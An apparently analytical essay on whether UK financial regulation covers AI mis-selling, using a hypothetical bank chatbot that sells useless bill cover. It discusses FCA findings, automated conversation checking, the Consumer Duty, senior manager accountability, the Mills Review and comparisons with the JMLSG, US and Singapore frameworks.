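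Inventories are also the only practical way to see how far a firm depends on one supplier. According to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*, the FCA told investment managers in March 2026 that it expected clear governance and oversight of AI, and named their reliance on outside providers as a source of concentration risk. A firm can't judge that risk if it doesn't know which of its tools run on the same provider's model. An accurate list of suppliers' systems is more valuable because most firms have limited knowledge of what is inside them.

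### The FCA's findings in October 2026

The FCA published its paper of good practice and areas for improvement on 19 October 2026. Two of the testing schemes behind the paper, both in the FCA's AI Lab, let the regulator watch systems during development. The Supercharged Sandbox gives firms computing power, data and AI tools for experiments, according to FOW (2026). AI Live Testing lets them try systems in real conditions with the regulator observing. The second group of live tests included payments by AI agents and AI-enabled targeted support for investments (FCA, 2026), so the regulator had seen systems similar to those that could mis-sell. Buzzacott reports that the FCA had also reopened a channel in May for firms to give their views on good AI practice.

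LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which reproduces a summary by law firm Latham & Watkins, divides the paper's examples into three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep working when something breaks). O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the FCA also saw a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers. A bank that accepts a supplier's assurance instead of running its own tests is an obvious example, since the supplier does not know which of the bank's customers are self-employed.

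The examples of good practice suggest that firms should match controls to the harm a system could do. Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass* quotes Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone, who said the FCA paper highlighted the importance of controls where AI informs decisions with "significant financial consequences for customers". On that reading, a bank should check an assistant that recommends investments far more closely than one that gives branch opening hours. That is sensible, and it again requires the bank to know which assistants it has.

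The weak oversight and monitoring gaps in Wraight's summary of the paper support premise 2, but the summary is less close to Zango's view on premise 3 than it appears. A bank that never reviews its chatbot's conversations has a monitoring gap. Zango's "mismatch" occurs when a bank reviews them diligently but passes them because it is looking for the wrong thing. The FCA's findings are good evidence of gaps but weaker evidence of the mismatch, which is harder to see from outside because the paperwork is in order.

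The two sources are not fully independent either. The FCA gathered some of its material by talking to industry and may have heard the same worries from the same compliance officers, though it had supervisory powers to examine firms and Zango did not. Law360 UK's report on the FCA's findings gives a figure of more than 200 firms. If that figure counts firms with failings, it suggests a problem well beyond Zango's "several" institutions. But the FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms, and it chose its examples to teach lessons rather than to measure how common each fault was.

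BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complained that the paper "shines little light on regulatory expectations". If he is right, it is more useful for showing that firms have a problem than for explaining how to solve it. The FCA intends to look harder at firms' AI. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision, and the FCA says it is becoming an "agentic regulator". If that means using AI agents to examine data from many firms, the FCA might spot a fault that six banks share before any of them does.

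### Could software check every conversation?

AI mis-selling would probably be easier to catch than PPI mis-selling was. Many PPI sales took place face to face, and years later nobody could say exactly what the seller had told the customer. A bank can store every word its AI assistant writes, have other software check every conversation overnight, and switch the assistant off within minutes.

Checking every conversation with AI would reveal faults much sooner than sampling, even if the software were far from perfect. Suppose an AI checker reads all 200,000 conversations a month, recognises 90 per cent of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the sound ones. If the fault affects 0.1 per cent of conversations, the checker flags 180 of the 200 faulty ones, along with about 4,000 sound ones. At five minutes each, staff could review the flagged conversations in about 350 hours, or a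 month's work for two or three people. Reading every conversation would take them nearly 17,000 hours. The checker would flag about six faulty conversations on the first day, whereas a monthly sample of 100 would probably miss the fault for most of a year.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI can judge AI. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-4 which of two chatbot answers was better. It agreed with human judges more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. Models have improved greatly since then. But the test measured which answer people preferred, and customers may well prefer a confident answer that misleads them. GPT-4 also tended to favour longer answers, and its choice could depend on which answer came first.

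A 90 per cent detection rate may be less reassuring than it sounds, because the checker's mistakes may not be random. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had four options, so models with no shared tendencies would have agreed about a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. If the assistant misreads an exclusion in the bill-cover policy, a checker that reads the same document may misread it too and pass every sale, in which case the bank would review all 200,000 conversations without finding the error.

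A checker can also lack the facts. The transcript of the hairdresser's purchase does not mention that she is self-employed, so no model could tell from it that the policy was useless to her. A good checker might notice that the assistant had not asked. It would be simpler to phone 50 recent buyers and ask whether they are employees and whether they have had medical treatment in the past two years. This would not rely on a language model understanding the policy, and it would expose the fault within days.

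### Human reviewers make mistakes too

The FCA found from its own pilots that validating a language model's output requires oversight from both human judgement and automated tools, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025). People can notice an unfair result that nobody thought to program a check for, but they are much less dependable when they have to approve a long series of machine decisions.

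Medical researchers have measured automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's suggestions, more carefully than finance researchers have. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 per cent to about 45 per cent. A "no issues found" heading on a transcript may influence a compliance officer in the same way.

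Rare faults are harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for target objects in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. In the example above, about one flag in 23 is a real fault, so reviewers would spend most of their day confirming that nothing was wrong. The exact rates won't carry over to reading conversations, but reviewers would face a similar pressure to expect another false alarm.

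A bank can test its reviewers by slipping invented conversations with known faults into their queue and counting how many they find. If they find 14 out of 20, the bank is probably missing about three in ten of the real faults of that kind, and can add a second reader or a better checker. The same test works on software. The test can't cover faults that nobody has thought of, so a bank would still need to compare groups of customers and call some of them.

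A bank with these controls would probably notice a large fault within days, so premise 3 would not hold for it. The FCA's findings suggest that many firms do not yet have such controls. Zango's contributors are right to expect slow detection at a firm that still relies on a small monthly sample and waits for complaints.

### Noticing and stopping

Being able to switch a system off at once helps little if, as at Knight Capital, nobody has decided when staff should do it. A bank needs to decide beforehand who can stop its assistant and on what evidence, for instance if more than one in twenty recent buyers were ineligible. It also has to find the people who have already bought, and a complete record of conversations would save the most time at this step.

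The early signs of mis-selling can also look like success, and the manager who would have to switch the assistant off may be getting praise for its sales. PPI lenders kept selling single-premium policies long after the regulator's first warnings, and they would have learned little new from complete transcripts.

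## Do UK rules already cover AI mis-selling?

A bank that mis-sells through a chatbot breaks the same rules as one that mis-sells through branch staff. The FCA has therefore said its regime has "enough regulatory bite" without new rules for AI.

A governance gap could still exist in the rules, in practical guidance on applying them, or in firms' ability to follow them. The hypothetical sale of bill cover to the hairdresser helps to tell these possibilities apart. The bank's AI assistant told her the policy would suit her, although the policy excluded her back trouble and she could never have claimed for redundancy.

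### What the bank owes the hairdresser

Her claim is against the bank. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) cites the Law Commission's view that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute the assistant.

The FCA's insurance sales rules require a firm that arranges payment protection to take reasonable steps to ensure that customers buy only policies under which they are eligible to claim. Bill cover falls under this rule because people buy it to keep up their payments if they lose their income. The rule applies however the firm makes the sale, so an AI assistant that never asks about employment puts the bank in breach just as a careless salesperson would.

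The Consumer Duty is broader and sets four outcomes that firms must work towards.

| Outcome | What the bank must do | How bill cover fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Products and services | Design the policy for a defined group and sell it to that group | The assistant sold redundancy cover to self-employed people |
| Price and value | Charge a reasonable price for the benefits | A quarter of buyers could never make a valid claim |
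| Consumer understanding | Give customers what they need to decide | The assistant left out the exclusion when she asked about her back |
| Consumer support | Help customers to use the policy and to complain | No failure at the sale, but a chatbot that blocked her complaint would be one |

Under the Duty, a firm that discovers it has caused foreseeable harm must also put it right, with redress where appropriate, even if nobody has complained. Most PPI customers got their money back only after they complained.

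### Which executive answers for the chatbot

Under the Senior Managers Regime, a bank makes named executives responsible for parts of its business and records each executive's responsibilities in a document. If the bank breaks a rule in an executive's area, regulators can fine or ban that person, but only if they show that the executive failed to take the steps they could reasonably expect of someone in that post.

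Executives are therefore not automatically to blame for a chatbot's mistake. They would have a good defence if they had insisted on eligibility questions and stopped sales when too many ineligible people were buying, but not if they had looked only at sales figures.

It may be unclear which executive is responsible. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes this as one of the first questions in applying the regime to AI, because many people may be involved. At the hypothetical bank, one executive runs retail sales, another runs technology and a third runs compliance. Latham & Watkins' *The AI Revolution* (2026) cites the regulators' 2024 survey, in which 84 per cent of firms had made named people responsible for AI. In that survey, 72 per cent named executives, 64 per cent named developers and data scientists, and 57 per cent named staff in the business areas that used it. Many firms must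 have named more than one group, so each group could assume that another was checking the AI. A bank can avoid this by writing the assistant into one executive's responsibilities before launch.

### Automated decisions and model checks

UK data protection law gives people extra rights when software alone makes a significant decision about them. The organisation must tell them about the decision, let them challenge it and provide a human review if they ask for one. The law sets stricter limits on such decisions if they use health data.

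These rights would help the hairdresser more with her claim than with the purchase. The assistant recommended bill cover, but she decided to buy it, so the sale probably doesn't count as an automated decision about her. If the insurer's software refused her claim without meaningful human involvement, she could demand that a person review it.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk concern a bank's internal checks. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in a letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that the principles apply to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. Under them, banks should list their models, rank them by importance, have independent staff validate them, and monitor them in use. The principles define a model broadly enough to include a language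 model.

The principles are supervisory expectations that apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, so many smaller lenders aren't covered. They are mainly meant to keep banks sound, but an independent test of the assistant could also reveal that it never asks about employment. A large bank that can't list its AI models already falls short of its regulator's expectations.

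### How customers would get their money back

The hairdresser can complain to the bank and then, for free, to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, and its decision binds the bank if she accepts it. She would not have to explain how the model works. The transcript would show what the assistant told her, and her tax records would show that she was self-employed.

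Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2026) records that in March the government and the FCA disagreed over whether the Consumer Duty could be excluded from the ombudsman's scope, which the FCA opposed. If it were excluded, the hairdresser would still have a case under the insurance sales rules, but a customer whose only complaint was that the assistant had steered them to the more expensive of two suitable policies might not.

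The ombudsman handles individual complaints, but the FCA can act for everyone affected. It can order one firm to compensate customers for a breach of its rules, or set up an industry-wide scheme, as it did for motor finance. The law allows an industry-wide scheme only for losses that customers could get a remedy for in court. The FCA did not give customers a right to sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty alone, so a scheme would probably need to be based on some other wrong. That is easy to find for bill cover, because customers can sue over a breach of the insurance sales rules. It would be harder to find if six banks' assistants had all steered people with poor spelling to the expensive version, which leaves a narrow gap in the rules.

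### When a supplier built the assistant

If a bank buys the assistant from another company, little changes for the customer, because firms "remain responsible for outcomes", according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The bank compensates the hairdresser and may then try to recover the money from its supplier.

How much the bank can recover from the supplier depends on their contract. Suppose the bank owes £22.5 million to 25,000 buyers of bill cover, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees of £2 million. Even if the supplier caused the whole problem with a careless update, the bank would bear at least £20.5 million, so it would have good reason to test updates itself.

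Its executives cannot pass their personal responsibility to the supplier either. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system run by a supplier, and many could not use their accounts properly. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised that supplier adequately. TSB had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. Although the case was about an IT failure, it is a warning to the many firms that now rely on assurances from AI suppliers.

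Regulators have some direct power over suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system. The regulators then oversee those services. Latham & Watkins reports that the Treasury made its first designations in July 2026. The regime suits outages better than mis-selling, because a faulty AI assistant may recommend the wrong policy while its service runs normally.

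### When the customer used an outside chatbot

Suppose the hairdresser asks a general chatbot such as ChatGPT about protecting her income, and it recommends bill cover. She buys the policy on the bank's website. The bank has given her no advice, but it must take reasonable steps to check that she could claim on it. A question on the order form about her employment would stop the sale. The rules on the seller therefore give her some protection even if the bad advice came from elsewhere.

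She has less protection if the chatbot persuades her to do something that involves no sale, such as cancelling a good insurance policy. The insurer that carries out her instruction may have done nothing wrong, and she can't take the chatbot's maker to the ombudsman. Consumer law might help her, but she would have to pursue the company herself.

A company needs FCA authorisation to carry on certain activities as a business, such as arranging insurance or giving investment advice. The legal boundary around these activities is called the regulatory perimeter. Mills argues that a general chatbot can influence people's decisions without clearly doing any of these activities. In the review's survey of 5,026 people, 16 per cent of those who did any personal finance task already used AI to help with it, and one in five of those users had uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements.

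Consumer advisers and advocacy groups also told the review about multiple cases of people making poor financial decisions because AI gave them inaccurate or incomplete information. The review gives neither the number of cases nor the amount of money lost, but the cases are better evidence of real harm than the consumer tests by Which? and others. They suggest that the earliest damage may come from chatbots that no financial firm controls.

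Liability is harder to settle when customers use personal AI agents. If the hairdresser's own agent fills in the bank's form and wrongly ticks "employee", the bank has asked the right question and received a false answer. She, the bank and the agent's maker could each argue that another of them should pay. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes that a firm unable to settle who is liable will probably ask the customer to confirm each step in person. That would protect her but remove most of the convenience of using an agent.

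### The Treasury Committee's complaint

The House of Commons Treasury Committee published its report on AI in financial services on 20 January 2026. The committee had received 84 written submissions, as well as letters from six large AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. The MPs concluded that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were taking a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm.

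The MPs started from the committee's figure that 75 per cent of UK financial firms were using AI, which Sagar (2026) reported in *Regulators and govt are ‘not doing enough’ to manage AI risks*. They worried that customers could not see how AI reached decisions about them, that lenders and insurers might exclude some people, and that AI search tools were giving unregulated financial advice. They also criticised the regulators for reacting to events, which left firms with "little practical clarity" about how existing rules applied to AI.

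The committee made three main recommendations, all with mis-selling or stability in mind:

- The FCA should publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) adds that this was to include how well senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee.
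- The Bank and the FCA should run stress tests designed for AI, to prepare firms for market shocks that automated systems might cause.
- The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year.

On mis-selling, the committee asked the FCA to explain its existing rules, so it disagreed with the FCA less than the phrase "not doing enough" suggests. Zango's contributors made almost the same complaint three months later, but the two complaints are not completely independent, because John Glen sits on the committee and took part in Zango's research.

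### The replies of April 2026

The authorities' replies appeared together on 16 April, and the Bank's was the most combative. Breeden wrote that the Bank did "not agree" that it was waiting to see, and listed its work since 2022, including a discussion paper with the FCA, the model risk principles, regular surveys, and three meetings with firms in late 2025 about what was holding back their use of AI. Many respondents to the 2022 paper had seen no regulatory barriers to using AI responsibly.

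Most of that work is about monitoring and financial stability, so it answers the charge of inactivity better than the complaint about unclear consumer rules. The letter also said that financial firms' use of generative AI and agents did not yet pose a systemic risk, though the risks could grow quickly. But a bank could mis-sell 25,000 insurance policies without putting the financial system at risk.

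The Treasury replied that existing rules require firms to manage the risks of technology. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the FCA pointed to its testing schemes and to a 2024 statement on how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply to AI. It also welcomed the government's plan to bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act. That law mainly covers harmful content, so it would not compensate someone who bought the wrong policy.

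All three authorities defended their record but moved towards what the committee had asked for. The FCA promised more guidance, and both the FCA and the Bank set out plans for testing AI scenarios.

Not all firms backed the committee. The banks' trade body, UK Finance (2025), had warned that even guidance on AI agents should not come "prematurely" and should address specific points of genuine uncertainty. It was concerned that early guidance could slow down useful products. Guidance written for chatbots that answer questions may be of little use for agents that move money. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models, the most advanced AI models, in the few months of the review.

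The EU's AI Act shows some limits of AI-specific law. It imposes special requirements on "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, but Latham & Watkins expected these requirements to be delayed until December 2027. The FCA's broader rules already cover an assistant that recommends an unsuitable fund, whereas the EU's high-risk category would not obviously include it.

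### What the Mills Review found

Sheldon Mills, an outgoing executive director of the FCA, led the review, which drew on meetings, consumer research and 140 written submissions. The report, published on 6 July 2026, concluded that the regulatory framework "remains sound" but would come under strain as people delegated more to AI. It describes five roles a person can have and assesses how well each set of rules works at each stage.

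| The person's role | What the AI does | Senior Managers Regime | Consumer Duty | Regulatory perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Works well | Works well | Works well |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts with the person | Works well | Works well | Becoming complex |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the person decides | Works well | Works well | Early pressure |
| Approver | Prepares actions for approval | Becoming complex | Becoming complex | Under pressure |
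| Observer | Acts within limits while the person monitors | Under pressure | Under pressure | May no longer fit |

The bill-cover assistant is hard to place on this scale. For the hairdresser it is at the middle stage, because it recommends and she decides, but for the bank it is at the last, because no employee approves the recommendation and staff only monitor the results. The review's confidence in personal accountability at the middle stage makes sense if a bank employee reads the AI's recommendation before acting on it. That confidence is harder to justify for a chatbot that talks directly to 200,000 customers a month, even if it never moves any money.

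The verdict also needs some caution because Mills, who writes of being "proud to help build" the approach behind the Consumer Duty, was judging a framework that the FCA itself had designed. Firms supported it too, and none argued for changing the Senior Managers Regime's model of accountability. Their support is good evidence that they can work with the rules but weaker evidence that the rules protect customers. Many firms also admitted having limited visibility into, or control over, the outside models they are responsible for.

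The review made seven recommendations to the FCA:

1. Review the perimeter within three to six months, looking at how people use general chatbots to manage their money.
2. Work more closely with other authorities, and agree how to respond to AI incidents that affect several firms.
3. Track the move towards autonomous systems, and explain how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply to them.
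4. Expand the AI Lab so that the FCA can assess models without relying on what firms or suppliers tell it.
5. Prepare for agents that act for customers, including rules on identity, consent and liability.
6. Use AI in the FCA's own supervision, with people still making the decisions.
7. Help to develop a free, trustworthy AI service that gives people financial information and guidance.

The third responds most directly to the complaint about guidance. The sixth could do most to speed up detection. If a supplier's update makes six banks mis-sell bill cover, each bank might receive two or three complaints a week and think little of it. A regulator that combined their data would see about 15 a week, all about the same product and starting after the same update. This would work only if firms sent the FCA detailed data promptly and sorted their complaints correctly.

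Mills also suggested that the FCA ask for stronger powers over critical suppliers and over harmful activities outside its regulatory perimeter. He did not call for a new set of AI rules in the review, but he did not claim that existing powers would always be enough.

### The FCA's plans for AI agents

The FCA took up part of the fifth recommendation in October. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the framework will cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Rusu (2026), the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, sets out the plan in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*.

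If the hairdresser's agent tried to buy bill cover, the bank would need to know whose agent it was and whether she had allowed it to buy insurance, perhaps up to a monthly limit. The two sides would also need a reliable way to complete the purchase and a rule about who pays if the agent gets something wrong. A good framework could settle the dispute over the wrongly ticked box before it arose, but so far the framework is only a plan.

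On 24 November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu reports that some agents may need authorisation at launch, while others may come within the rules as their makers add features. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that a technology company could be regulated once its agents can arrange loans or carry out other transactions for customers. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) describes the FCA's page as a reminder of financial firms' existing obligations.

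Six days later, the FCA was still stressing that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). These statements narrow the gap around outside chatbots, because a company that lets its chatbot arrange loans can no longer easily claim it thought it was exempt. They help much less when someone follows a chatbot's bad suggestion and makes the transaction themselves.

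Burges Salmon notes that the Bank of England has raised the possibility of a regulatory framework designed for autonomous agents, with "kill switches" to protect markets from system-wide harm. This is in tension with the argument that existing rules are enough, although the Bank was thinking of markets rather than mis-selling.

### Are rules, guidance or capability missing?

The evidence does not show a serious gap in the rules for a bank's own chatbot. Several rules forbid the sale to the hairdresser, at least one executive is accountable for the area where it happened, and she can seek redress for free. Most of the gaps involve general chatbots and personal agents outside the bank.

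There is better evidence of a gap in guidance. The Treasury Committee, the Mills Review and the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* all report that firms want more clarity about existing rules. In its submission, *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, the industry body TheCityUK asks for it particularly where unregulated technology providers are involved. Suppose a bank's staff mislead one customer in 100 and its AI assistant misleads one in 1,000. The assistant is safer, but if it serves 200,000 customers a month, it still misleads about 200 of them. The Consumer Duty doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, and the Senior Managers Regime doesn't specify how many conversations an executive should have someone check.

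Firms also have a selfish reason to ask for guidance, because an executive who has followed it can more easily claim to have taken reasonable steps. The FCA has a reason to avoid being too exact. If its guidance told firms to read 300 conversations a month, a firm might do that and stop looking for other problems. The good and poor practice paper it published in October is a compromise, and at least one lawyer found it too vague to make clear what the FCA expects.

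The capability gap matters most when banks themselves mis-sell. A bank does not need new guidance to know that it should ask whether a customer is employed before selling redundancy cover. Large banks are already expected to list their models, yet several institutions told Zango they could not identify all their AI tools. With better guidance, such firms would know what to record and test, but they would still have to hire the people and build the systems to do it.

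### PPI broke the rules too

Firms sold about 15 million PPI policies after the FSA began regulating insurance sales in January 2005. The FSA's rules required firms to treat customers fairly and give them clear information, and many of those sales broke the rules. A rule against AI mis-selling is therefore poor evidence that firms will obey it.

Defenders of the current regime can reply that its two main parts came after the mis-selling of PPI. The Senior Managers Regime began for banks in March 2016, and the Consumer Duty in July 2023. A PPI policy like Mrs Plevin's, where most of the premium went on commission, would have been very hard to defend under the Duty's fair value test. Under the Duty, firms must also monitor what happens to their customers, and their boards must review the results at least once a year.

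Personal accountability also changes the incentives, because an executive who could lose their career has a reason to stop mis-selling even when the bank would profit from it. Suppose a bank collects £22.5 million in premiums for bill cover from people who could never claim on it, and would have to repay £25 million with interest if the FCA found out. If the bank puts the chance of discovery at 50 per cent, the expected cost is only £12.5 million, so mis-selling is profitable. Redress alone would deter the bank only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 90 per cent. Adding a £20 million fine would lower that threshold to 50 per cent. Mills similarly says the regime could discourage firms from treating penalties as a cost of growth.

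Motor finance makes that reply less convincing. Discretionary commission continued for almost five years after the Senior Managers Regime began for banks, until the FCA banned it in January 2021. Banks bear more than half the cost of the redress scheme. Their executives could say that the law on disclosure was less clear than the rules PPI sellers had broken. An executive in charge of an AI assistant might also say that the rules were unclear about how much testing is reasonable, which is a good argument for the FCA to clarify this before a scandal.

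The Consumer Duty is harder to judge because it has been in force for just over three years, and customers can take longer than that to discover that an insurance policy is useless. Annual board reviews also suit products that change slowly. If a bank updates its assistant every week, the board could receive one report covering about 50 versions, and a fault that caused mis-selling for a fortnight would affect only two of them.

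## Would a shared industry standard help?

A bank may know that it should ask customers about their employment but not how many test conversations to run before launching an AI assistant, or who should read the results. Zango wants the industry to answer such questions once, in a shared document. According to Zango's press release, carried by Financial IT, the report calls for "practitioner-built, sector-specific implementation guidance". People who work in finance would write it with regulators' involvement, and it would explain how to meet existing duties without adding new ones. The release does not name a body to write the guidance or include a sample of it.

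The model for the shared standard is guidance from the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG), which tells financial firms how to follow the laws against money laundering. The release correctly describes this guidance as government-endorsed but not mandatory, but it leaves out the clauses in Acts and regulations that give the guidance most of its force.

### How the JMLSG works

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income. The law requires banks to check who their customers are and to report suspicions, but banks also need to know what to do in cases such as a pensioner with no passport. The JMLSG began working on questions like this with the Bank of England in 1990, according to Levi's *The Legal and Institutional Infrastructure of Anti-Money Laundering*.

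JMLSG's members are the 14 trade associations listed on its website, including UK Finance, the Association of British Insurers and the Building Societies Association. No consumer group is a member.

When the law changes, the group publishes draft amendments, takes comments, issues a final text and sends it to the Treasury, where a minister decides whether to approve it. JMLSG's *Other helpful material* (2017) records one case, in which the group published proposed changes on 17 November 2017 and revised guidance on 21 December. Firms could use the new text at once, but it gained legal status only when the minister approved it.

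The guidance uses "must" for what the law or the FCA's rules require and "should" for one way of meeting a requirement, though a firm may choose another. JMLSG warns firms not to treat the guidance as a checklist, and advises those that depart from good practice to write down their reasons, because the FCA may ask for them.

### What courts and regulators must do with it

The Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds regulations of 2017 give the guidance legal weight in two situations. When the FCA decides whether a firm has broken the regulations, it must consider whether the firm followed relevant guidance. In a criminal trial for the same breach, where the maximum sentence is two years in prison, the court must decide whether the defendant followed it. Relevant guidance includes any that a trade association issues and the Treasury approves.

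Section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, which makes it a crime for people in regulated businesses not to report money laundering that they suspect or ought to suspect, has a similar clause. The court must consider whether the accused followed Treasury-approved guidance. According to *FCG 1.1 What is the FCG?*, the FCA has also promised to take the JMLSG's text into account when it decides whether a firm broke the rules.

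None of these provisions makes the guidance a complete defence. A court can still convict a bank that it finds followed the guidance, and JMLSG warns that following it does not guarantee that a firm will avoid liability. A bank can also show that it took all reasonable steps even if it ignored the guidance.

These clauses apply only to guidance on financial crime, so courts would not have to consider an AI guide under them, even if trade associations wrote it and a minister approved it. Parliament could pass a similar clause for AI, which would take time, or the FCA could promise to take the guide into account.

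Compliance Monitor's *Industry guidance to receive FSA seal of approval* describes three options the FSA considered for guidance from trade bodies. Under a "safe harbour", following the guidance would count as compliance, but this needed changes to the FSA's Handbook. "Implicit recognition" would bind nobody. The FSA generally favoured the third option, a "sturdy breakwater", which would bind only the FSA. Its system for confirming industry guidance took effect in September 2007, according to WiredGov's *Industry Guidance key role in Principles-Based Regulation* (2007).

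The choice between a breakwater and a safe harbour could affect whether customers get refunds. Suppose a bank fully follows an AI guide, and its assistant still sells bill cover to 25,000 people who can never claim on it. With a breakwater, the FCA might be unable to fine the bank, but the customers could still seek refunds. A safe harbour could also weaken their case for refunds, because the bank could argue that it had broken no rule.

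### The American framework

Zango's release contrasts the UK with the United States, where the Treasury led a partnership involving 108 financial institutions. Taft Stettinius & Hollister's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* adds that federal and state regulators took part. Mcarthur's *US Announces Cybersecurity, AI Risk Management Initiative* (2026) reported that the Treasury would release six resources during February. One of them, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, builds on a framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, released for all industries in 2023.

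The new framework lists 230 control objectives, which state what a firm's controls should achieve. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, they cover governance, data, model development, validation, monitoring, third-party risk and consumer protection. Many specify who should be responsible and what evidence a firm should keep for an auditor.

A firm does not have to meet all 230. It first fills in a questionnaire that places it at one of four stages, described in Schneider Downs' *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute’s Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*.

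| Stage | How the firm uses AI |
|---|---|
| Initial | A few AI features, with few protections |
| Minimal | Low-risk uses |
| Evolving | High-risk uses in live service |
| Embedded | AI throughout the organisation |

In FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook*, each stage adds controls to those of the earlier stages. A small lender that uses AI only to summarise meetings would probably be at the minimal stage, while a bank whose assistant sells insurance would be at least at the evolving stage. But firms assess themselves, so those that most need the stricter controls could skip them. A bank that cannot list its AI tools, for example, may place itself at too low a stage.

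The framework is not legally binding. ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) describes it as "soft law" that is likely to become a reference point in regulators' examinations, internal audits and supplier contracts. A bank could then have to explain to an examiner why it left out a control, even though no law required it.

### What Singapore published

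Zango's release also states that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published an equivalent in March. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes two relevant publications from that month. MAS released an AI risk management toolkit on 20 March, and the Association of Banks in Singapore published a handbook on controls for generative AI on 24 March.

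The toolkit came out of Project MindForge, an industry initiative. MAS developed it with 24 industry partners, and it contains case studies and a handbook on putting controls into practice, according to MLex's *Singapore rolls out AI risk management toolkit for financial institutions* (2026). Yeo (2026), in *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*, reported that DBS, a large Singaporean bank, was among those that supplied case studies, and that MAS would set up a working group.

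MAS has also proposed its own guidelines on AI risk. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* says that a handbook for executives from the same project is a companion to these guidelines. The guidelines were still a proposal in March, so Singapore had published practical help for meeting its regulator's expectations before those expectations were final.

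### Is either one the equivalent the UK lacks?

Both countries have a detailed practical guide to AI controls for the whole financial sector, which the UK lacked in April 2026. The UK's model risk principles cover only some banks. But neither foreign guide has the legal weight of JMLSG guidance.

| Document | Who produced it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| JMLSG guidance | 14 UK trade associations | Courts and the FCA must consider it once a minister approves it |
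| US framework | Treasury-led partnership with 108 institutions | Voluntary |
| Singapore toolkit | The regulator and 24 industry partners | Support for guidelines still in draft in March 2026 |
| Singapore handbook on generative AI | Association of Banks in Singapore | Industry guidance |

The UK could therefore match the United States or Singapore without any new law. A British bank could start with the American list. KPMG's *Deconstructing Cyber Risk Institute* names the EU's AI Act and the MAS guidelines among the standards that informed the list, and describes global harmonisation as one of the list's goals. The bank would still need an account of how each control relates to the Consumer Duty or the Senior Managers Regime. Writing that account is a smaller job than writing a standard from nothing, and it is the part that firms told the Treasury Committee and the Mills Review they wanted.

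All these AI documents are also less than a year old, so it is too early to judge whether they have prevented any harm.

### One control in three versions

Suppose the bank wants to test its bill-cover assistant before releasing it. The table summarises the relevant UK duty, then gives two invented examples, one in the style of the American framework and one in the style of the JMLSG.

| Source | What the bank would read |
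|---|---|
| Consumer Duty | Act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and, where appropriate, test communications before customers receive them. |
| US-style control | The institution tests customer-facing AI against documented criteria before release. A named owner approves the results and keeps them for audit. |
| JMLSG-style guidance | A firm **must** take reasonable steps to ensure that customers buy payment protection only if they could claim on it. Before release, testers **should** pose as at least 300 customers who could not claim, and the firm **should** delay the release if any of them is able to buy. A firm that uses another method **should** record why. |

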